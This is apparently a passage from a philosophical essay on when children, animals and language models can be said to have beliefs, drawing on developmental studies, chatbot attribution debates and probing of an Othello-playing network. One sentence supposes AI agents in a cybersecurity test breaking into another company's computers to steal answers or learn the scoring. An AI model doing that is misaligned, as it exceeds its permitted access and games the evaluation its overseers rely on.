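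Asking Theo to find an animal can help us tell these apart, but asking him to name more animals can't. Jean Thomson and Robin Chapman (1977) found that some children who overextend a word when they speak still choose correctly when they hear it. If Theo picks the dog over the sheep when someone says "Where's the dog?", he may know what the word means. But he might also use "dog" for both and pick the dog as the better example, so we should also show him a sheep and a ball, ask for the dog, and see whether he hesitates.

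Finding out what Theo expects also helps. If he thinks the sheep is a dog, he should be surprised when it bleats, but he might not be if he merely uses the word "dog" too broadly.

Jerome Wakefield uses evidence of this sort to reinterpret Freud's case of Little Hans. *Analysis Of A Phobia In A Five-Year-Old Boy* (Freud, 1909) describes how Hans called his penis his *Wiwimacher*, which James Strachey translated as "widdler". At about three and a half, Hans saw his newborn sister in the bath and remarked that her widdler was still quite small. Freud assumed that the word meant *penis*, so he took Hans to be wrong about something in plain view. He thought Hans was defending himself against a fear of losing his own penis.

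Wakefield (2015), in *Concept Representation in the Child*, argues that Hans came to use the word for any organ for urinating. If so, Hans's belief about his sister was true, and Freud thought it was false because he assigned Hans the wrong concept. Wakefield adds that German speakers tend to apply the word to both sexes, so Hans would have been using it much as others did.

Hans's early uses of "widdler" fit both readings, because every widdler he knew about was both a penis and an organ for urinating. He also applied the word to a cow's udder and a monkey's tail until somebody corrected him. But he was surprised to see milk come out of the udder, so he had evidently expected something else. He therefore had a false belief about the udder, and wasn't just using the word loosely.

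The best evidence comes from two conversations when Hans was nearly five, in which his replies would depend on which of the two meanings he gave the word. His father told him that girls and women have no widdlers. Hans asked how they urinate, then, and his father said instead that theirs aren't like his. Hans accepted this. Later his father said that Hans's sister's wouldn't look like Hans's even when she had grown up, and Hans answered that he knew that, and that it would be the same as now but bigger. This is hard to reconcile with his thinking that she had a small penis. The father's remarks helped show which meaning Hans had in mind, just as moving the swimming class to Thursday would help show whether the girl uses "Tuesday" to mean swimming day.

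Wakefield is persuasive about these conversations, but they took place more than a year after the remark in the bath. By then Hans's mother had twice told him that she had a widdler, and his father's retreat may have taught him the broader meaning. Wakefield allows that the word might have had both meanings for Hans. Jonathan Lear, whom Wakefield criticises, thinks Hans had no definite concept, only a loose collection of things that seemed alike to him. If Lear is right about the remark in the bath, there may be no fact about which of the two beliefs Hans had, because neither "penis" nor "organ for urinating" captures what he had in mind.

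We can ask the same question about Mina. If she uses "four" to mean *a lot*, seven ducks was a correct answer. Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Gelman (2004) tested this idea with children who couldn't yet give six things. An experimenter told them that a box held six objects, then either shook it or changed the number of objects inside. The children tended to say that "six" still applied after the shaking but not after the number had changed. A lot of objects is still a lot when someone adds another, so the children can't have been using "six" to mean *a lot*. They seem to have known that it stands for a particular number without knowing which. Such a child understands something about the word, and we might describe Mina's belief better by saying she thinks there is a certain number of ducks and that its name is "four".

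### When do children have the concept of belief?

If Davidson is right that only a creature with the concept of belief has beliefs, neither Mina nor Hans believed anything until they had that concept. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test for it in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. To answer correctly, a child must point to where Maxi thinks the chocolate is rather than where she knows it is. None of the three-year-olds answered correctly in both versions of the story, but 57% of children aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine.

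If this test measures what Davidson had in mind, most three-year-olds believe nothing. A defender of his view could reply that children have the concept much earlier and that the test is too hard. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) seemed to provide evidence for this with 56 infants aged 15 months. The infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. In some cases, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see. In those cases, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief.

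Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) got a similar result from chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched films in which someone in an ape costume hid behind one of two haystacks while a man looked on, then moved and finally left while he was away. When the man returned, 30 of the 40 apes looked towards either haystack, and 20 of these looked first at the one where he should have expected to find the costumed figure. If the apes were looking at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten. A second experiment, with a hidden object, gave better evidence: 17 of the 22 apes that looked towards either hiding place looked first at the one where the man should have expected the object to be (p = 0.02).

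The haystack experiment was based on a test that Victoria Southgate and colleagues gave to two-year-olds in 2007. Attempts to repeat their result with children have mostly failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, could not repeat it with 48 two- and three-year-olds, or in a second attempt with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, used the original films with 160 two-year-olds, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the children looked to the correct place even when they could predict what the person in the film would do without considering any false belief. The films may therefore be poor at getting children to look ahead.

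ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes researchers on both sides of the dispute, therefore made new films and began with an easier question. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people look in different places depending on whether someone else knows a fact. They did not test false belief. The participants were 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, from 37 laboratories, and 703 adults, from 34 laboratories.

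In the films, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box, then moves to the other. The bear either sees this or is behind a door the whole time. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the researchers record which exit viewers watch. Viewers who take account of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear saw where the mouse went. Lucie Zimmer, a member of the collaboration, reports the full results in her dissertation. We can work out the following averages from the researchers' statistical model.

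| | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear didn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers' looking time at the mouse's exit | 56% | 66% |
| Adults' looking time at the mouse's exit | 58% | 38% |

The adults distinguished the two cases as the researchers had predicted. The toddlers showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers can't yet explain. One possible reason is that the ignorant bear was away for longer, which gave the toddlers more time to forget the first box. The mouse was also still in the second box, which may have drawn their attention there, whereas in the films for apes the thing to find had left the scene by the end.

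Even the adults' results don't quite fit the idea that they were tracking ignorance. A bear that doesn't know where the mouse went should be equally likely to choose either exit, but the adults looked mostly at the wrong one. If people expect someone who doesn't know something to get it wrong, they could pass many false-belief tests without thinking about beliefs.

It is unclear how much of the infant evidence is reliable. Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019) describe a puzzling mixture of successful, partial and failed replications in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*. Failures with films like Southgate's, which test where infants look before an event, don't directly refute Onishi and Baillargeon's result, because they measured how long infants looked afterwards. But McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing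 minds* that an infant may look longer because she is surprised, interested or confused, or because she prefers what she sees. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) analysed 76 studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* and concluded that infants respond both to how new a scene looks and to how unexpected it is. So a longer look isn't always a reaction to appearance alone, but it doesn't show that the infant was thinking about a belief.

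One variant of the infant test is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that infants attribute beliefs. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, replaced the person who had the false belief with someone else and reported that infants generalized the belief to the new person. Someone who understood what beliefs are wouldn't expect the new person to share a mistake she'd had no chance to make.

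Rakoczy (2012) argues in *Do infants have a theory of mind?* that the infant results, even if they turn out to be reliable, wouldn't show that infants have beliefs about beliefs, because some of the information in our heads lacks the flexibility of a belief. For example, our brains track tiny differences in timing to tell speech sounds apart, but we can't use this information to decide anything else. An infant's sensitivity to what others have seen may be similarly isolated if it affects only where she looks.

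Researchers who credit infants with the concept often reply that infants have it but can't yet use it in harder tasks. Rakoczy answers that a state isn't a belief unless it plays a part in reasoning or rational action. The same answer applies to Gelman and Gallistel if a child's supposed understanding of counting never helps her count anything out. It is less convincing when a child succeeds in some tasks and fails in others, because the state then plays some part in her reasoning or action.

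Children also say "think" before they fully understand it. In another study in her dissertation, Zimmer told 199 children aged 27 months that one cartoon character "knows" an object is in one box and that another "thinks" it is in a different one. The children tended to look at the knower's box before anyone asked where the object was, but at the thinker's box after the question. At 36 months, 131 of the children showed a similar pattern. They may have learned that "know" expresses more confidence than "think" years before most children can explain the difference.

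None of this gives much reason to doubt that toddlers have beliefs. Toddlers watching the ManyBabies films looked at the exit nearest the mouse's box, so they had presumably kept track of where the mouse was and expected the bear to go there. It would be strange to say that Mina can't think her ducks are in the bath until she understands that Maxi is wrong about his chocolate.

### Treating a child as a speaker

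Mina's father may have been wrong to say that she knew there were four ducks, but speaking to her as if she did could still help her learn. Susan Levine and colleagues (2010) visited 44 families while the children were between 14 and 30 months old. The more the parents talked about numbers, the better their children understood number words at nearly four. Similarly, Elizabeth Meins and colleagues (2002) found that mothers who made more apt comments about what their six-month-olds were thinking or feeling had children who did better on tests like Maxi's at about four. These are correlations, and parents who talk like this may differ from others in many ways, including what their children inherit from them.

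Such talk might still work by teaching children that a word has right and wrong uses. When an experimenter says "Can you fix it so that there are five?", she treats the child as someone who meant to give five and got it wrong. A child who attaches no meaning to "five" has nothing to fix, but the request shows her that some handfuls are right and others wrong, and that people expect her to care which. In Greenberg's terms, adults hold her answerable to the standards of a concept before she can meet them. The mother who says "No, tomorrow's Wednesday" does this with the word "Tuesday".

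This means that attributing beliefs can help produce them, but it doesn't support ascriptivism. Mina learns from her father's questions and corrections because she can remember them, compare them with what she did and change what she does next. A thermostat learns nothing from being told that it feels cold. The help also takes time. If Mina can count out four ducks in the spring, the way her father talks to her may be part of the reason, but what he told the visitor in the autumn was still false.

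## What attribution-based accounts say about current AI systems

Chatbots also get their words from people, though nobody teaches them one word at a time, as Mina's father teaches her. Every chatbot contains a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, each token, which can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) explains how developers train these models. First, the network predicts how existing texts continue, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the right word more probable, such as "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". Then people or other AI systems rate its replies, and further adjustments make highly rated replies more likely. To answer a user, the finished chatbot picks a probable next word, adds it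 to the conversation, and repeats this with the longer text until the reply is complete. The parameters no longer change, so what a user said ten minutes ago affects the reply only because it is still in the text.

Interpretationists can ignore nearly all of this, because they ask whether a stable set of beliefs and desires best explains what the system does. Suppose Priya tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts and asks it to plan a week of dinners. If we assume that it believes she is allergic and wants to help her, we can predict that it will leave walnuts out of the salad, suggest seeds instead and warn her about shop-bought pesto. Nobody could predict this by working through billions of parameters. So far, the chatbot looks more like Mrs Gardner's caller than a thermostat.

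### From what they do to what they believe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that all viable interpretationist theories count language agents as believers. They define language agents as systems that use a language model to observe, remember and plan, which a bare chatbot doesn't do. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager is an agent with a short biography. A program records the agent's observations in English in a file called a memory stream. The language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

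One villager's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that it is hard to see what these conversations had in common without the goal. They think the best candidates for the agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory stream, which resemble the sentences in Fodor's belief box except that anyone can read them. But someone could have worked out what the agent wanted just by watching the village, without ever seeing the memory stream.

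The claim is slightly too strong, because an interpretationist who also requires a certain inner organisation could reasonably disagree. On Dennett's view, the agents are clearly believers. Davidson would ask whether they have the concept of belief, but they do better by his standards than Malcolm's dog because they can talk to each other about the same party.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary chatbots, but they start from simple observations rather than a theory of belief. For example, when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands us and answers. They then argue that mental capacities are connected, so that whatever answers questions knows things, whatever knows things believes things, and whatever acts has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT has a complete set of these capacities.

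They accuse many sceptics of moving without argument from "ChatGPT is autocomplete" to "ChatGPT is just autocomplete". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also think sceptics make too much of ChatGPT's mistakes. Children make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, but we don't conclude that they have no thoughts.

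Both replies are fair, but they don't show that the original observation is true. A judge who had typed to Block's look-up machine for an hour would also say it understood her. She might take this back when she learned how it worked, as Mina's father took back his remark about the ducks. If "answers" means only that the system produces a correct answer, a speaking clock answers questions too, and we can't infer from answering that a system knows anything. If it means more, we need a reason to think ChatGPT does it.

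*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It argues that our everyday practice gives us a defeasible reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, because we can understand these states in undemanding terms. It also argues that we should be more careful about attributing conscious experience. On this view, we may say that Priya's chatbot believes she is allergic to nuts unless we find a reason not to.

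### Do AI systems act for reasons?

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident. They argue that language models represent the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have robust dispositions to act. Such dispositions matter to interpretationists because they attribute beliefs and desires together. On their view, a system that never acted to promote a goal would have no beliefs, however much information it stored.

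Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text does not rule out a chatbot having beliefs and desires, because a person whose whole life consisted of sending messages could still have them. Some language models also control machinery, such as a robot arm that picks up a bag of crisps when asked.

Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which Mei and colleagues had chatbots play the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. One version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of behaviour suggests that the models can reason about other players, but it might show only that earlier numbers in the conversation influence later ones.

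Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a chatbot's answer. If it tells a cheerful user to accept a job and a gloomy one to turn down the same job, it is hard to say what it believes about the job. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, the chatbot might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. But we could explain almost any answer afterwards by saying the chatbot expected it to please. This explanation is only useful if it also lets us predict which answer each user will get.

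The published version of Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint also discusses coding agents, which can break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. It gives three reasons for caution: users set these agents' goals, each session starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones, and training gives the agents a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt.

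The first two reasons for doubt are not very persuasive. An employee can want to finish a report even though her manager told her to write it. The Smallville agents already kept memories from one day to the next, and a belief need not last long. A man who forgets everything within five minutes can still believe, for those five minutes, that the kettle is on. The patchwork is a better reason for doubt because it raises the problem of instability again.

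Investigators could explain the behaviour of AI agents much as they would explain a person's. If some agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers, they might want to steal the answers or to find out how the test is scored. Either motive would explain the break-in, so an investigator would have to choose between them by looking at what else the agents did and wrote.

Coding agents' behavior is hard to describe without mentioning goals, so Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about action now look weaker than in 2024. Their doubts about stability remain, because an agent that pursues one goal for days might pursue a quite different one if somebody reworded its instructions.

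### Attributing too much

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) argues that interpretationism leads us to attribute mental states too freely. We evolved to work out what other people are thinking, and this ability is fairly reliable with creatures whose brains resemble ours. Fluent text from a chatbot also triggers it, but DeVita argues that in this case it misleads us. We might say that a robot vacuum cleaner moves as it does because it wants to clean the flat, but in his view this doesn't describe what is really happening.

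A constitutive interpretationist would reply that there is no further fact for the description to match. But DeVita is right that our reactions to a chatbot are poor evidence that it has beliefs. Interpretationists should rely only on how well attributing a belief to something predicts its behaviour, not on how natural the attribution feels. His objection is a bigger problem for an ascriptivist who lets our usual standards decide whether something has beliefs, if those standards developed for people and animals.

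DeVita proposes describing AI systems in neutral terms. Suppose someone asks a system what colour the sky is. If the system draws on its stored information and returns a single true answer with certainty, he says it is in a K-state, which is something like knowing. If it gives its answers degrees of certainty between 0 and 1, it is in a B-state, something like believing. If it ranks the possible answers relative to a goal and gives the highest-ranked one, it is in a D-state, something like desiring.

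Talking about B-states avoids the word "believes" but leaves out much of what made the word useful. A B-state is a way of handling a question, whereas the belief that Priya is allergic should also affect which recipes the chatbot suggests when nobody has asked about allergies, and it should lead an agent that orders her groceries to check the labels. DeVita also says that a system must be "interpretable as" handling questions in the right way to be in a B-state, so he hasn't entirely replaced interpretation.

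*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) identifies a problem peculiar to language models. They learn by imitating what people write, so if a chatbot talks like someone with a certain belief, it may be because it has the belief or because it is continuing the text as a believer would. The same doubt doesn't arise when an injured animal behaves as if it is in pain, because we don't suppose that it learned to do so by imitating other animals in pain.

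Imitation sometimes clearly explains what an AI system says better than belief does. In 2025, Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius said that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shopkeepers say this sort of thing, which easily explains the words, and a system without a body couldn't act on them. A sensible interpreter would therefore give the remark little weight as evidence of what Claudius believed.

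Behavior can be explained by both imitation and belief. Children learn a great deal by imitation, including how to count. When a coding agent finds a fault in a program nobody has seen before, it can't copy the answer from anyone. We may still say that it learned to find faults by imitating programmers, but we can't predict from this which line it will change next. If we attribute to it the belief that the fault is in line 40, we can predict that it will change that line.

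### Actors without a script

Chatbots also change what they say when users ask them to play a part. If Priya asks hers to answer as a pirate cook, it may say that it lost a leg off Jamaica but still leave the walnuts out of her salad. We can explain both by supposing that it still believes she is allergic to walnuts and is only pretending about the leg. Role-play is therefore compatible with stable beliefs, as long as the chatbot changes only what the part requires.

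Some philosophers think that the helpful assistant is only a role the model plays. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares this view with two others. People who regard language models as "mindless machines" think it is false and inappropriate to attribute beliefs to them, often because they think next-word prediction already explains everything the models do. Shevlin replies that we can describe most intelligent systems at several levels, as Marr did, and that a description at one level doesn't make the others redundant. For example, we can say that a person's skin monitors whether it is too hot or too cold, that it does so by comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and that nerves carry the signals.

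Shevlin accepts that inner workings matter for some mental concepts. For example, people without mental imagery can often tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, and we say that they do it without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. He calls such concepts "deep" and suggests that belief and desire are "shallow", so that very different mechanisms could produce them. Anyone who thinks that beliefs must be inner causes will say that belief is deeper than he suggests.

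On the "mere roleplay" view, attributing beliefs to a chatbot is useful but not literally true, as when we say that a character in a play suspects his wife. Shevlin develops this view from a more cautious proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) also treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, and argues that we can learn from it as we learn from fiction. A reader can learn facts about the Napoleonic Wars from a well-researched novel whose narrator never existed. Similarly, Priya could learn from a chatbot that Madrid is the capital of Spain even if the chatbot believes nothing.

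Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, suggests that chatbots play a game whose aim is to make suitable conversational moves. An interpretationist can treat this as a rival interpretation. Dennett's chess computer has beliefs about the board and wants to win. A chatbot might likewise believe that "Madrid" is a good reply and want to reply well, without believing anything about Madrid. This interpretation is plausible for a system that only chats, but less so for an agent that is asked to arrange a trip to the Spanish capital, books a hotel in Madrid and chooses a flight that arrives before check-in closes.

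Shevlin's main objection to the roleplay view is that playing a role requires an actor with real intentions. When an improvising actor makes a character sound angry, we explain it by the actor's intention to portray anger. If a chatbot has no such intentions, we need another explanation of why treating it as a character works so well. We could appeal to the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, so the result has no single author. He thinks the comparison suits early language models, which drifted from one voice to another. Current assistants keep to a purpose while they search the web or examine a user's photographs. Block could credit the programmers with everything his machine said, but nobody wrote the reply to Priya's photograph of what is left in her fridge.

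Shevlin proposes regarding language models as "minimal cognitive agents", to which we can attribute beliefs and desires in a limited way. We would ask how far a system has a belief, along several dimensions, rather than whether it has one. Priya's chatbot might do well at drawing inferences from her allergy and badly at remembering it a week later. A graded answer fits the mixed evidence better than a yes or no. But philosophers would still disagree about which dimensions to include, and a representationalist would want to include whether an inner state with the right content causes the replies.

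### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief", which lets people discuss these systems without first settling what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief if a suitable scheme of interpretation would make sense of its behaviour by attributing the corresponding belief to it. Quasi-desires are similar. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's explanation that interpretationists define belief in exactly this way, though Chalmers doesn't offer the definition as a theory of belief.

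According to Chalmers, a system can have quasi-beliefs without having any mental states. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the flat, quasi-believes that the flat occupies a certain space and quasi-desires to cover it. People have quasi-beliefs too, since we can interpret their behaviour in the same way, so something with quasi-beliefs can also have beliefs. Someone who says that chatbots have *only* quasi-beliefs is therefore making a further claim, which needs an argument.

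Calling something a quasi-belief leaves open whether it is a belief. Interpretationists say it always is. Block's look-up machine has many quasi-beliefs, but if Block is right, it has no beliefs. Having a quasi-belief also differs from nominally possessing a concept. The girl who only echoed her brother may nominally have the concept of Tuesday, but she has no quasi-belief about Tuesday, because attributing one to her would not help predict anything else she does.

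DeVita complains that explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs are hollow and may cause us to overlook what is distinctive about AI systems. Such explanations are certainly incomplete, but they can still be informative. If a coding agent quasi-believes that it is writing a program for Linux when the user has a Mac, we can expect it to use the wrong commands and can correct it. Two engineers can agree about this even if one of them thinks no machine believes anything.

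Congdon also objects that if he tells a chatbot to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, and he doubts that something so easily reversed is a psychological state. He prefers to say that such systems predict and steer. Chalmers thinks that chatbots are consistent enough about enough things to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they lack them where their answers conflict. This seems reasonable, and the chatbot playing a villain may be pretending, as the pirate was. But the term "quasi-belief" isn't completely neutral. It commits us to the claim that one interpretation fits the behaviour well enough, which may be false for some topics, even though it doesn't commit us to real beliefs.

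### Which thing is the believer?

To apply the interpretationist's biconditional, we need to know which behaviour is S's. This is obvious for a dog, but with a chatbot we have to decide which outputs belong together before we can interpret them. Several things might have the belief that Priya is allergic to nuts.

One candidate is the model, but thousands of other people may be talking to the same model, which is recommending walnut cake to some of them. Chalmers also points out that a model is just a set of numbers that can't do anything until hardware runs it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because the chips that process Priya's message also process other people's, and her next message may go to different chips.

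We could instead identify the believer with what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, a single copy of the model that runs on different hardware at different times. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this sort of thing to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but it is a real thing that customers can add to and empty. However, the company might switch Priya to a cheaper model halfway through her conversation. If the new model receives the whole conversation and goes on avoiding nuts, it is natural to say she is still talking to the same thing.

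Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. When Priya's conversation so far passes from one running instance to another, the second is the successor of the first. Something like memory holds the thread together, and Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which one body has separate personalities at work and at home. On this view, Priya's thread has the quasi-belief about her allergy, but the same model's threads with other people do not.

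Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion in a chatbot conversation is an illusion. One response might come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a written record connecting them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, discuss his comparison with a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the previous doctor's notes, but doesn't become that doctor. They object that two running copies of a model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions, and that the second such doctor would plausibly continue the first one's mental life. This objection doesn't work if the company has switched models. Congdon goes further and suggests that different models could take turns to supply each word. He expects the text would still make sense, and concludes that there is no lasting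 thread beneath it.

An interpretationist can accept this. If the replies keep avoiding nuts, attributing the belief still predicts them, whatever produces each word. Keeling and Street rely on the same idea when they argue that the believer is the character who emerges in the conversation between the user and the language model. They don't claim to show that interpretationism is true, but they think that if it is, the character's beliefs are real patterns, because we need them to predict the conversation efficiently. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away*, because we can explain everything in those conversations by what the castaway thinks.

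Not every character passes this test. Keeling and Street imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard. We can predict much of the game by attributing thoughts to the queen and the bard, but explaining the game with two minds is simpler than explaining it with four, so only Roberta and Callum have beliefs.

The same reasoning suggests that Priya's pirate is not a believer. If the pirate believes that it lost a leg, we still have to explain why it drops its accent and answers plainly when she asks whether she needs to call a doctor. We can explain both the claim about the leg and the plain answer by supposing that the thread is pretending to be a pirate. The thread is harder to distinguish from the ordinary assistant, since in most conversations the thread never speaks in any other voice.

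## Whether language models have inner states that work as beliefs

Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner causes will accept that Priya's chatbot believes she is allergic to nuts only if some state of its network means that she is allergic and helps to keep walnuts out of her salad. Being able to predict the chatbot's recipes by assuming it has this belief isn't enough.

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs of a man called Karl from all the facts about him as a physical system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with Davidson's version of the problem, in which the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on. Nobody has ever known that much about a person, as Lewis's version requires, but engineers have this kind of access to language models. They can read every number in a network, change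 any of them and run the same conversation again. But they have no reliable way to infer beliefs from these numbers.

### Reading a network's activity

For each token of text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the network modifies them in turn, and the last layer turns them into a prediction. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover particular information from the activations. For example, to look for information about allergies, they could collect thousands of conversations, label each one by whether the user has an allergy, and record the activations at one layer. The probe receives the activations but not the text. If it labels new conversations correctly, the activations must contain the information.

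The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of activations. If there were only two activations, *a* and *b*, a trained probe might output "allergic" whenever 2*a* − *b* is positive and "not allergic" when it is negative. Activations of 0.9 and 0.4 would give 1.4, and so "allergic", while 0.2 and 0.8 would give −0.4, and so "not allergic".

This probe could be right every time even if the network never used *a*. The later layers might select recipes using only *b*, or using something the probe never received. The activation would then be like the screen in Stich's head, an accurate record that a surgeon could remove without changing Stich's behavior.

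Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations partway through the computation and observing the output. They could lower *a* from 0.9 to 0.1, which brings the sum down to −0.2, and let the network finish its reply. If walnuts appear in the salad, the network was using *a* to plan the menu. If the menu stays the same, it probably wasn't. If the reply turns into gibberish, we learn only that the change damaged the network. A convincing intervention has a specific effect that the researchers could predict from what they think the state means.

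### Learning Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the position of the other discs.

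Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million lists of legal but otherwise random moves in the board game Othello. Each move was a token that named a square, and the model had to predict a legal next move. It received no rules or picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that square C4 is next to B4. Its first choice of move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

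Memorizing games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy of the model without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Even so, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on an untrained network, while always answering "empty" would get about 47% wrong. Even the untrained network therefore carried a good deal of information about the board, since different moves produced different activations, but it wasn't using this information to find legal moves.

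To test whether the trained network used it, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as one with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. Each adjustment followed the rule

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *x* stands for the activations, *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this in later layers, which would otherwise have brought back information about the original board. Then they checked whether the network's predictions were legal on the altered board.

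Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the test on 1,000 positions. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for instance, they counted the illegal moves among the network's ten most favoured and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 2.72 such errors without an intervention and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method. The method worked even when no legal game could have led to the altered board, so the network can't have been recalling what people play in that position.

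### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues found that probes that computed only weighted sums were right about 99.6% of squares when trained to distinguish the discs of the player whose turn it was from the opponent's. Li and colleagues had earlier concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated form, because their probes of this kind were wrong about at least 20% of squares, but those probes had been trained to make the wrong distinction.

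Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *s* be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black when *m* × *s* is 1 and white when it is −1. A simple probe computes only a weighted sum, which can't reproduce this product, so it couldn't recover the colour from a network that stores *m*. The more elaborate probes could, because they did some of the calculation themselves.

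If Wakefield is right, Freud made a similar mistake about Little Hans by assigning him a concept that fitted most of the evidence but wasn't the one Hans used. Similarly, "one of mine on E6" describes what the network represents more accurately than the natural description, "a black disc on E6". The correction also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors on average.

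Their other finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that the board state causes the moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, on which most empty squares are legal moves. Yet changing the board state near the end of a game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. So an intervention can show that a state is able to control the output without showing that it produced the output on an ordinary occasion. The same difficulty arose with Alice, whose desire to send emails could have caused her to go to the office but didn't that day.

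*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the research to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and finds that the models learned very similar features of it. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But the study mainly strengthens the evidence that the models contain information about the board, which was already the least doubtful part of the case.

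### When information becomes representation

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent it to the tree. To be a representation, a state might also need effects that depend on the information it carries, a structure that mirrors what it is about, or the function of carrying that information. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet these conditions, which are the main ones philosophers have proposed.

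The Othello network does well on all of these. The probes show that its activations carry information about the board, and the interventions show that this information affects its predictions. Its states also mirror the board, with a part for each square that changes when the disc on that square changes owner. As for function, training strengthened whatever helped the network predict legal moves, and tracking the discs helps. This is reasonably analogous to how natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood.

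Jacqueline Harding adds that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The interventions suggest that the network's states can do this, because when researchers alter its activations, the network makes moves that suit a board different from the actual one. Mistakes that researchers hadn't induced would be even better evidence. If the network chose an illegal move, and the probe decoded a board on which that move would have been legal, we could reasonably say that the network had misrepresented the position.

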